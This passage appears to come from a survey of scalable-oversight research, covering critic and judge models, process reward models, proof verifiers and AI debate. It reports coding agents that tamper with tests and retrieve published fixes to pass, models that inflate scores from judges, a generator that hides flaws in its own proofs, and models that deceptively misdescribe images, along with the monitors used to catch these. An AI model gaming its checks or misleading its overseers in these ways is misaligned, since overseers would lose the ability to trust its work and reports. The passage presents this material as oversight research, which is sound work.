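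Researchers can still train critics for open-ended work by using people or a stronger model as teachers. Yang and colleagues cite CritiqueLLM, a 2024 model that writes critiques of generated text. Tang and colleagues cite MultiCritique, which trains smaller models on feedback from models such as GPT-4, but they point out that no stronger model is available to train a critic of the most capable model.

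The OpenAI studies give some evidence from outside mathematics and code. Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries, which people had to check. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which didn't involve code. Second contractors reviewed answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated as flawless. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Contractors who see a critique may also agree with it too easily.

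Planting errors is the most promising of these methods for tasks without an answer key. For example, a doctor could add a dangerous drug interaction to a model's advice, and critics that find it would earn a reward. The doctor wouldn't have to list everything else wrong with the answer. But planting errors takes experts' time, and planted errors differ from the ones models make. Tang and colleagues' experiment with automatically generated bugs suggests that a model can't yet easily replace the expert.

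Training still relies on human ratings for the rest of a critique. A critic can therefore learn to make plausible but false objections, and open-ended tasks have no unit tests to expose them.

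## AI judges, reward models and proof verifiers

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use a judge model to evaluate answers. The reward model in RLHF is a judge that produces only a number. Newer judges also write explanations, as critic models do, but researchers test them mainly on their verdicts.

To build a judge, researchers collect pairs of answers and record which one people prefer. They then either instruct a general model to judge or train a specialised model on such comparisons, and measure how often the judge agrees with people on new pairs.

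### Auto-J and CritiqueLLM

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University sorted questions into 58 types, such as planning an event or writing code, and wrote 332 criteria for good answers. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers using these criteria, and the researchers discarded its judgments wherever they contradicted an existing human preference. They trained their judge, Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, on the remaining 3,436 comparisons and on GPT-4's critiques of 960 single answers.

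Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The researchers therefore showed Auto-J each pair of answers in both orders, and counted an agreement only if both verdicts matched the human one. On 1,392 pairs, Auto-J agreed with people 54.8% of the time, ChatGPT 42.7% and GPT-4 61.9%. Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders for 83.4% of pairs, which means about a third of those consistent verdicts differed from the human ones. Ties explain some of this, since people rated more than a quarter of the pairs as equally good.

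Auto-J's explanations are less reliable than they look. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to grill salmon. The answer gives a cooking time for each side and a test for doneness (the fish should flake easily with a fork), but Auto-J's critique lists both as missing. Li and colleagues present this as a good critique. Their four human evaluators preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's by 46% to 36%. A version of Auto-J that gave only verdicts agreed with people just as often (55.0%), so the explanations did not improve its accuracy.

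*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University, trained a judge with 6 billion parameters. The company Zhipu AI paid for the computing power and annotation, and several of the researchers were interns there. GPT-4 first wrote a reference answer to each question, which people checked and corrected. GPT-4 then used the reference to criticise other models' answers, and rewrote its critiques so that they no longer mentioned the reference. The researchers trained the judge on both versions of the critiques.

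The table shows how well it matched human judgments on AlignBench, a set of difficult Chinese-language tasks, with and without a reference answer.

| Measure | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on pairs of answers | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Correlation with human scores, single answers | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with human scores, averages for eight models | 0.995 | 0.954 |

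A judge can therefore rank whole models almost perfectly but judge individual answers poorly, because many of its mistakes cancel out in an average. Ranking models well is enough for a leaderboard, but an overseer deciding whether to act on a particular answer needs the accuracy in the upper rows. The right-hand column describes that overseer's situation.

### What agreement with people can't show

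Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of proofs and choose the worse proof in 20 of them because it contains a plausible-looking gap. A judge that made the same choices, including the 20 mistakes, would agree with the annotators 100% of the time, while a judge that always chose the better proof would agree with them 80% of the time. Selecting the judge with the higher agreement rate would therefore select the less accurate one.

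Training on human preferences has the same problem. When Li and colleagues discarded GPT-4's judgments that contradicted people, they also discarded any in which GPT-4 was right and the people were wrong. This filter is sensible for an email to one's family, because people know what they want it to say, but less sensible for work that people cannot judge. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) nevertheless calls human evaluation the gold standard for testing judges.

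Ke and colleagues encountered this limit when they considered using human critiques for comparison. They found good ones hard to collect for AlignBench, especially without reference answers, because the tasks were so difficult and varied. They also had ChatGPT revise its answers using CritiqueLLM's critiques. Its average score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.39 to 6.53, but its scores in logical reasoning and mathematics fell. In the failures the researchers examined, the critiques were wrong about the reasoning.

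A model that is more capable of producing good answers is not necessarily a more reliable judge of them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* cites earlier research in which models were sometimes better at answering than at evaluating. For example, a model might reject its own answer to a mathematics problem.

Auto-J and CritiqueLLM are useful for comparing chatbots, but they don't pass the capability-gap test. Both learned from GPT-4, which was more capable than most of the models they judged, and their verdicts were checked only against human opinion. A proper test needs tasks whose correct answers don't depend on annotators' opinions, which is one reason so much of this research moved to mathematics.

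### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Training a process reward model used to require people to mark each step, which is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human marks with an automatic estimate. Its lead and senior authors are at Peking University, and others are at DeepSeek, Tsinghua and universities in Hong Kong and the United States.

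They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. Another model tries several times to finish the solution from each step, as in the automatic labelling for DeepCritic. The step's soft label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one attempt does, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs, and five eggs break. How many whole eggs are left? The correct answer is 31. With eight attempts per step, the labels for a faulty solution might look like this:

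| Step | Attempts that reach 31 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 eggs | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 36 + 5 = 41 eggs | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The shop has 41 whole eggs left | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake is in the middle row, but the model corrected it in one of the eight attempts, so the hard label counts the step as good. The opposite error can happen when a correct step leads into a part of the problem that the model can't solve. Then all eight attempts fail and the step gets a 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces some noise. They used the hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training.

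They used these labels to train reward models on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems. Each solution's score is the score of its worst step. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these step scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for training on scores for whole solutions.

The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem. In one case, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked from the solutions of a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It chose a correct solution for 47.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 45.4% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. A smaller model was thus helping to supervise a larger one, but the gap in ability was small, since the model that the reward model was built on scored 44.2% on the same problems with majority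 voting.

### ProcessBench and the state of error detection

Wang and colleagues tested whether their scores led to more correct answers, but not whether the scores located the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) tests error detection directly. It is company research from Alibaba's Qwen team, but university groups also use the benchmark.

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The metric is the same F1 score used for DeepCritic.

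Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. Even they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. At least three annotators checked each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues note that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard cases. ProcessBench therefore measures how well models find errors that experts can agree on when they have reference solutions.

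The first row of the table gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained a wrong step. The other rows give F1 scores. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the harder sets.

| Percent | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, faulty reasoning | 3.5 | 18.8 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Process reward model trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
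| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with the right answer reached it by faulty reasoning. This undermines Math-Shepherd's method, which assumes that a step leading to the right answer is sound, and any training that rewards only the final answer. Comparing final answers can also go wrong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), by the company Skywork, examined programs that do this and found that one dropped the exponent from a².

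General models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict did better than specialised reward models. The o1-mini result is almost two years old, and reasoning models have improved a lot since, so the best of them probably score near the maximum on ProcessBench.

Specialised step scorers have made less progress. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still uses ProcessBench. Its method beat an ordinary process reward model trained under the same conditions by 9.2%, but the best overall score came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an Alibaba model trained on a large amount of additional step-level data. A model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low, so accurate step labels are still a bottleneck for this kind of verifier.

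### DeepSeek's reward model

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek and Tsinghua returned to judging answers of any kind. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each question, criticises the answers according to them, and then gives a score, whereas GPT-4 used a fixed list of criteria for Auto-J. The largest published version has 27 billion parameters and was made by further training Google's Gemma 2.

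Because the principles differ from run to run, the researchers can run the judge repeatedly and combine the results by voting. For a travel plan, one run might emphasise cost and another whether the trains connect. Adding a separate model, which they call a meta reward model, improved the results beyond simple voting. The researchers report that running the 27-billion-parameter judge more times helped more than using a larger judge, in a comparison with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

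If this holds up elsewhere, an overseer could use more computing time to make up for having a smaller model. But voting, like combining several weak supervisors, doesn't remove the mistakes that all the runs share.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A judge that only has to predict a score can, like DeepCritic, be right for the wrong reasons. *The Critique of Critique* (2024), from the group behind Auto-J, tried to measure this by breaking critiques into small units of information and evaluating those. It found that open critique models often made factual errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a check into training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They all worked at DeepSeek, so this is company research.

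The DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and predict this grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the verifier's, its reward was

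$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

To stop the verifier from justifying correct grades with nonexistent flaws, the researchers also had experts score its analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade based on a nonexistent flaw can receive zero reward.

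The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades remained equally accurate. However, the verifier had been trained to raise this score, so some of the improvement could be a better fit to the meta-verifier's weaknesses.

Next, the researchers trained a generator to write proofs and then grade them itself. The proof's grade from the verifier makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how well the generator's assessment matches the verifier's and whether the reasons hold up. If the meta-verifier accepts the reasons in full, the rewards are:

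| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. Before this training, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. But the generator learns to predict the verifier's assessment, which is the same as honest reporting only when the verifier is right.

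As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the grading. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade survived this check, the proof got that grade. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading, and Shao and colleagues report that its grades matched expert judgment well.

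For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

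### Oversight or a training signal

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues wanted a verifier that keeps up as the generator gets stronger and works without a reference solution, because open problems don't have one. They also rely on the idea that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it.

The experiments still don't include an overseer weaker than the model it oversees. In every round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then used it as the starting point for the generator. In the final competition runs, a single model wrote the proofs and checked them. The method is mainly a way to use extra computing time and some expert grading to make a model better at mathematics, and the researchers present it that way too.

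The final grading by experts is still useful evidence. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and where the model fell short, it could usually identify what was actually wrong. This suggests that the verifier had not simply learned to approve whatever the generator wrote. However, the three contests have only 24 problems in total, and all have known solutions.

A direct test would keep the verifier fixed, train increasingly strong generators against it, and have mathematicians grade the proofs it accepts. If a growing share of those proofs were wrong, the verifier would be losing its ability to oversee the generators. DeepSeek instead retrained the verifier in each round, which is better engineering but does not show whether a fixed verifier could oversee stronger generators.

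### Exploiting tests and judges

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines how to train coding agents, which are models that edit software and run commands on their own. It argues that for these agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. If so, most oversight methods rely on an assumption, that checking is easier, which fails in one of the most important commercial uses of AI.

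A common way to train a coding agent is to give it a real bug from a public project and reward it if its fix passes the project's tests. The agent can also pass by looking up the fix that the project's developers already published. In one case, researchers removed later changes from the project's history before training and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Agents tampered with the test scripts in 8.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed less often than average.

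The researchers then added a monitor that reads the agent's whole record of commands, file edits and network requests, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, another agent looked for new tricks for the researchers to add to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three sets of programming tasks. The top row is the sum of the other two.

| Percent of tasks | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
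|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Passed, with a suspicious shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed, without one | 40.2 | 60.5 |

The model that cheated passed the tests more often, so someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen it, but the monitored model solved about 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. The same monitor shaped the training and detected the shortcuts, so any shortcut it didn't recognise would count as an honest solution.

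Judge models were also exploitable. The Qwen team scored web pages with a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, and the model in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This did not work on a judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and training with that judge gave better results. The screenshot judge showed the same pattern as CritiqueLLM. It ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons.

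The researchers call users the most faithful verifiers, and they trained another model on the reactions of Alibaba's own engineers to a coding assistant. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, from 54.2% to 59.8%. Experienced engineers can often tell when code is wrong. But for work that users can't check, this method would reward whatever satisfies them, which is the problem Wen and colleagues studied in RLHF.

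The paper comes closest to scalable oversight when it evaluates whole software projects, which may have no ready-made tests. An evaluator, Qwen-Plus, read the specification, wrote its own tests and graded projects by several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers compared its grades with results from a test suite they kept separate. Qwen-Plus was probably weaker than at least some of the models it graded, so the experiment comes close to passing the capability-gap test.

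At first, the evaluator often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired bugs before grading or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. These averages combine projects from all the models, so they don't show whether the evaluator did worse on code from models stronger than itself.

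## Debate between models

An evaluator such as Qwen-Plus has to find the flaws in a model's work by itself. In an oversight debate, a second model, which can be as capable as the first, looks for the flaws, and the evaluator only has to decide which model is right.

### The 2018 protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method at OpenAI. A debate works as follows:

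1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, for example the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training makes each agent better at winning.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and whether debate leads to true answers depends on it. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. If it does, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, users could skip the debate and take an agent's first answer.

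Often the judge can't read everything relevant to the question, so the debaters may reveal short passages, as long as they can't forge them. Suppose the question is whether a 60-page inspection report allows lorries on the north span of a bridge, and the judge hasn't seen the report. The first debater claims that it does and quotes a sentence from page 12, which states that the span carried 40 tonnes without sagging. The second debater quotes the next sentence, which states that this test took place before the discovery of a cracked bearing. The first replies that the crack is harmless, but has no passage to support this. The second then quotes page 31, which allows only cars on the span until engineers replace the bearing. The judge decides against lorries after reading three sentences of the report.

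The false answer was hard to defend because it had to be consistent with all 60 pages, while the second debater needed only one page that contradicted it. But the judge would have been wrong if the debate had ended after the first quotation. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who prefers a holiday in Bali to one in Alaska, changes their mind on hearing that their passport won't arrive in time, and changes it back on learning that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate should therefore continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

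The researchers' only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture, and the agents chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Language models were not yet good enough for debates in natural language.

### What debate can achieve in theory

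Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work out. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, although there are only six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second count is wrong, so he asks her to split that range. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number and finds that it is 3 × 5.

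Each split halves the range, so a million numbers would take only about 20 splits. In general, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE by debate, if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges aren't algorithms and real models don't play perfectly.

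The analogy also assumes that the honest debater can do an enormous amount of work. Bob has to know the correct count for every range, and no computer could find these counts for a number with hundreds of digits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Google DeepMind, 2023) introduces protocols that avoid this problem. The number of steps the honest side needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 method for checking long simulations did not.

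Bob can also always tell which half of the range contains the error, an ability real debaters may lack. A dishonest debater could divide a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. All three also co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

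The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried to connect this theory to decisions about real systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Multi-agent debate

Research groups in China began with multi-agent debate, within months of ChatGPT's release. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, found that a model confident in a wrong answer tends to keep it when asked to reflect. The researchers call this "degeneration of thought".

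For example, suppose a car travels to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and a model gives the average speed as 45 km/h. When the model checks its work, it may average the two speeds again. A second model told to disagree would have to look for another answer, and might notice that the car spends twice as long on the slow leg, so the average is 40 km/h. In the researchers' method, several models argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate and derives a final solution. The method worked well only if the models disagreed moderately and the debate could end early.

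This method has a judge, as oversight debates do, but the judge's task is to get a better answer to a reasoning problem out of the group, and the judge doesn't have to be weaker or less informed than the debaters. Equally capable models could use the method, so its success wouldn't show whether someone less capable could supervise them.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses multi-agent debate to evaluate chatbots. The lead and senior authors are at Tsinghua, with co-authors at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Several copies of one model, each with a different role, discuss two answers to a question, then decide by majority vote which is better.

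The researchers compared these decisions with those of human annotators on 80 open-ended questions. With two copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion, agreement rose from 53.8% for a single copy to 60.0%, or five more matching decisions. With GPT-4, it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, or two more. On average, individual annotators agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time. The different roles were necessary, because copies of ChatGPT with identical instructions did no better than a single copy.

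ChatEval fails both parts of the capability-gap test. Its evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, so they were at least as capable as the models they evaluated. ChatEval compared their judgments with human opinion, so its results have the same limits as those for any judge model tested this way.

Later work has mostly continued in the same direction. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers a whole field of such methods. Two studies by partly overlapping groups aim at better answers. In *A Picture Is Worth a Graph* (2024), Zheng, Wei and colleagues, led from Hong Kong, organised debates about images around a graph so that the models wouldn't lose track of the question. In *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming*, Liang, Wei and Zheng tried to reduce the number of invented details in models' answers.

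*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to oversight by using debate to evaluate the safety of language models. But a safety evaluation tests oversight only if the evaluator is at a disadvantage. Most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Two Chinese experiments with weaker judges

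At least one Chinese university group has tested debate with a judge weaker than the debaters. In the debate version of their February 2024 SciQ experiment, Sang and colleagues used a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters to judge a debate between two copies of Qwen-7B. In the second and third rounds, each debater rewrote its explanation after reading its opponent's, and the judge received only the latest pair of explanations.

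| | Judge's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| After one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| After two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| After three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |

One question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". One debater defended it by saying that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. The other explained that organic chemistry studies carbon compounds. The judge accepted "hydrogen", although it rejected the same answer when the researchers asked it directly.

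Sang and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't handle long arguments, and they also suggest that debate may be unsuitable for questions with definite answers. The second explanation seems doubtful, because Irving and colleagues' own examples, such as counting primes, have definite answers. A more likely problem is that neither debater could prove anything to the judge. It had only two conflicting statements and its own limited knowledge of chemistry, whereas the judge in the bridge example could rely on genuine quotations.

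Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results by training the weaker model to use the debates. Their affiliation on the published paper is Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, not DAMO Academy, but it is company research either way. The method has four steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B take opposite sides on each question. The first argues for its answer, the second argues for the other answer and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
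2. The researchers add the transcript to the question and fine-tune a weak model, Qwen-7B, on half of the data with correct labels.
3. They repeat this to get four weak models, each trained on a different set of debates. The average of the four models' predictions becomes the label for each question in the other half.
4. They fine-tune Qwen-14B on these labels.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with the PGR (the share of the gap recovered) in brackets. AnthropicHH consists of pairs of chatbot replies, and the same researchers also used the other three datasets for their selective method.

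| | CosmosQA | BoolQ | SciQ | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no debate | 87.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain training | 88.2 (30.4) | 88.0 (51.3) | 91.5 (44.1) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Student, confidence loss | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.2 (56.4) | 91.4 (41.2) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Student, product loss | 88.1 (26.1) | 88.1 (53.8) | 91.6 (47.1) | 49.2 (20.0) |
| Student, debate with one weak model | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.2 (56.4) | 91.7 (50.0) | 49.5 (35.0) |
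| Student, four weak models, same debates | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.3 (59.0) | 91.8 (52.9) | 49.7 (45.0) |
| Student, four weak models, different debates | 88.8 (56.5) | 88.7 (69.2) | 92.6 (76.5) | 50.2 (70.0) |
| Ceiling | 89.8 | 89.9 | 93.4 | 50.8 |

The full method has the highest PGR on all four datasets, but the gaps between the weak model and the ceiling are only 2 to 4 points. The method improved accuracy over plain training by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The AnthropicHH results mean very little, because there are only two possible answers and even the ceiling is less than a point above the 50% expected from guessing. None of the models had learned the task, so a PGR of 70% doesn't show that the student recovered any useful ability.

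The table also shows that most of the gain appeared only when each weak model had its own set of debates. With one weak model, debate added at most 0.2 points to the accuracy of plain training, and four weak models trained on the same debates were hardly better. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of debates was key to the gain. Results improved noticeably between three and four weak models, but adding more did not help further.

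Lang and colleagues compared debate with two simpler kinds of help. In consultancy, one copy of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random. In market-making, it argues against whichever answer the weak model currently prefers. Debate beat both on every dataset. They acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also gave the weak model three turns of argument, while the other two methods gave it only one.

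Accuracy fell steadily when debates ran past three turns, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-14B's difficulty in following long transcripts. One of their examples suggests that even the third turn may have contained little that was new. The debaters disagree about whether electromagnets can lift scrap iron, and the second falsely claims that the magnetic field is too weak. The first debater replies only by repeating that electromagnets do lift such materials. Lang and colleagues consider this a convincing refutation, but someone who knew nothing about electromagnets would have no reason to believe it.

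The experiment narrowly passes the capability-gap test, because a 7-billion-parameter model helps supervise one twice its size and the researchers score the result against an answer key. Lang and colleagues describe the small difference in size as a limitation. They also call their study the first demonstration that combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization improves alignment. Sang and colleagues had combined the two almost a year earlier, and got a negative result for debate but a positive one when the strong model supplied background information.

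### Peking University's debates about images

A third Chinese study, *Debate with Images*, is about catching a model that misleads its user. Fang, Hou and colleagues, all at Peking University, collected 1,013 situations in which a model has a reason to misdescribe a picture. In one, a user with little writing experience asks for an advertisement for a beach, and the photograph shows pollution. The model may detect the pollution and leave it out. The paper's summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted it in 2026, distinguishes such behaviour from an ordinary mistake.

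As a single judge, GPT-4o classified only 61.5% of the replies correctly and missed half of the deceptive ones. In the Peking University method, two or more models take opposite positions on whether a reply is deceptive, and another model reads the debate and decides. The debaters must support their arguments by marking or enlarging parts of the picture, or by estimating distances in it. For example, a reply might call a small kitchen very spacious because a wide-angle lens makes it look larger, and a debater can expose this by estimating the distance to the back wall.

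This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by a factor of 1.25, to about 77% if the baseline was the single judge's 61.5%. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, rose by a factor of 1.5. The human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Independent raters who classified the replies without knowing how the researchers had designed the cases agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

Fang and colleagues argue, in a version of the central claim from 2018, that a false statement about something visible in a picture takes more evidence to maintain than a true one, because the dishonest debater must avoid or explain away whatever contradicts it. Their purpose is also closer to oversight than ChatEval's. But the judge sees the picture as well as the debate, so it has no less information than the debaters, and the method doesn't require it to be weaker than them or the model under suspicion.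 Fang and colleagues, too, measure success against human labels.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) shows how to create the missing gap between what the debaters and the judge know. Two models that can see a picture argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge that can't see it decides from their arguments alone. Fang and colleagues could test their method similarly by showing the judge only the parts of a picture that the debaters choose to reveal.

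These three Chinese studies turned up in English-language searches for papers already known by title. The searches didn't cover Chinese-language publications or the whole topic of debate, so they can't show how rare such studies are. A proper search would also need to use Chinese terms such as 可扩展监督 (scalable oversight) and 辩论 (debate).

### Western experiments

Parrish and colleagues ran the first Western experiments with human judges and reported in two papers from 2022 that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate does help people supervise unreliable experts. Khan and colleagues (2024) concluded that debates between more persuasive language models lead to more truthful answers.

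*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) replaced the human judge with a weaker model and tried several kinds of task. Debate was better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. On tasks without this difference in information, the results were mixed. This fits Sang and colleagues' negative result, since their debaters had no source to quote. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had suggested. When the debaters could choose which answer to defend, the judge accepted a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

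Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (two from Palaestra Research and one independent) tested debates about code and logic in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Debate improved on their baselines only if the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. This may be why Sang and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter judge did worse with debate, while Lang and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter models did slightly better.

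An expanded version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics and shows how much the judge depends on the critic, the debater who criticises the answer. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. With two other pairs, recall was 0.25 and 0.34 lower when the critic was wrong. The researchers therefore expect debate to help only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is probably from the same project, since its acknowledgements are almost identical.

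Judges matter even more in training, because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an AI judge to reward a model during reinforcement learning. The researchers weakened this judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable when the model answered, an opponent responded and the model replied. They were less reliable without the model's reply, and least reliable with only the answer. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With a normal judge, the final reply brought no benefit in preliminary experiments, presumably because that judge could already assess the answers well enough.

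A judge's reasoning habits can also cause problems. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), language models write each debater's statements from two separate plans. One sets the facts, evidence and conclusion, and the other sets how the argument connects them, so researchers can change how an argument persuades without changing its content. The researchers conclude that cognitive biases compromise debate, which challenges the assumption that an honest debater can always win by having the better evidence.

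### How few groups do this work

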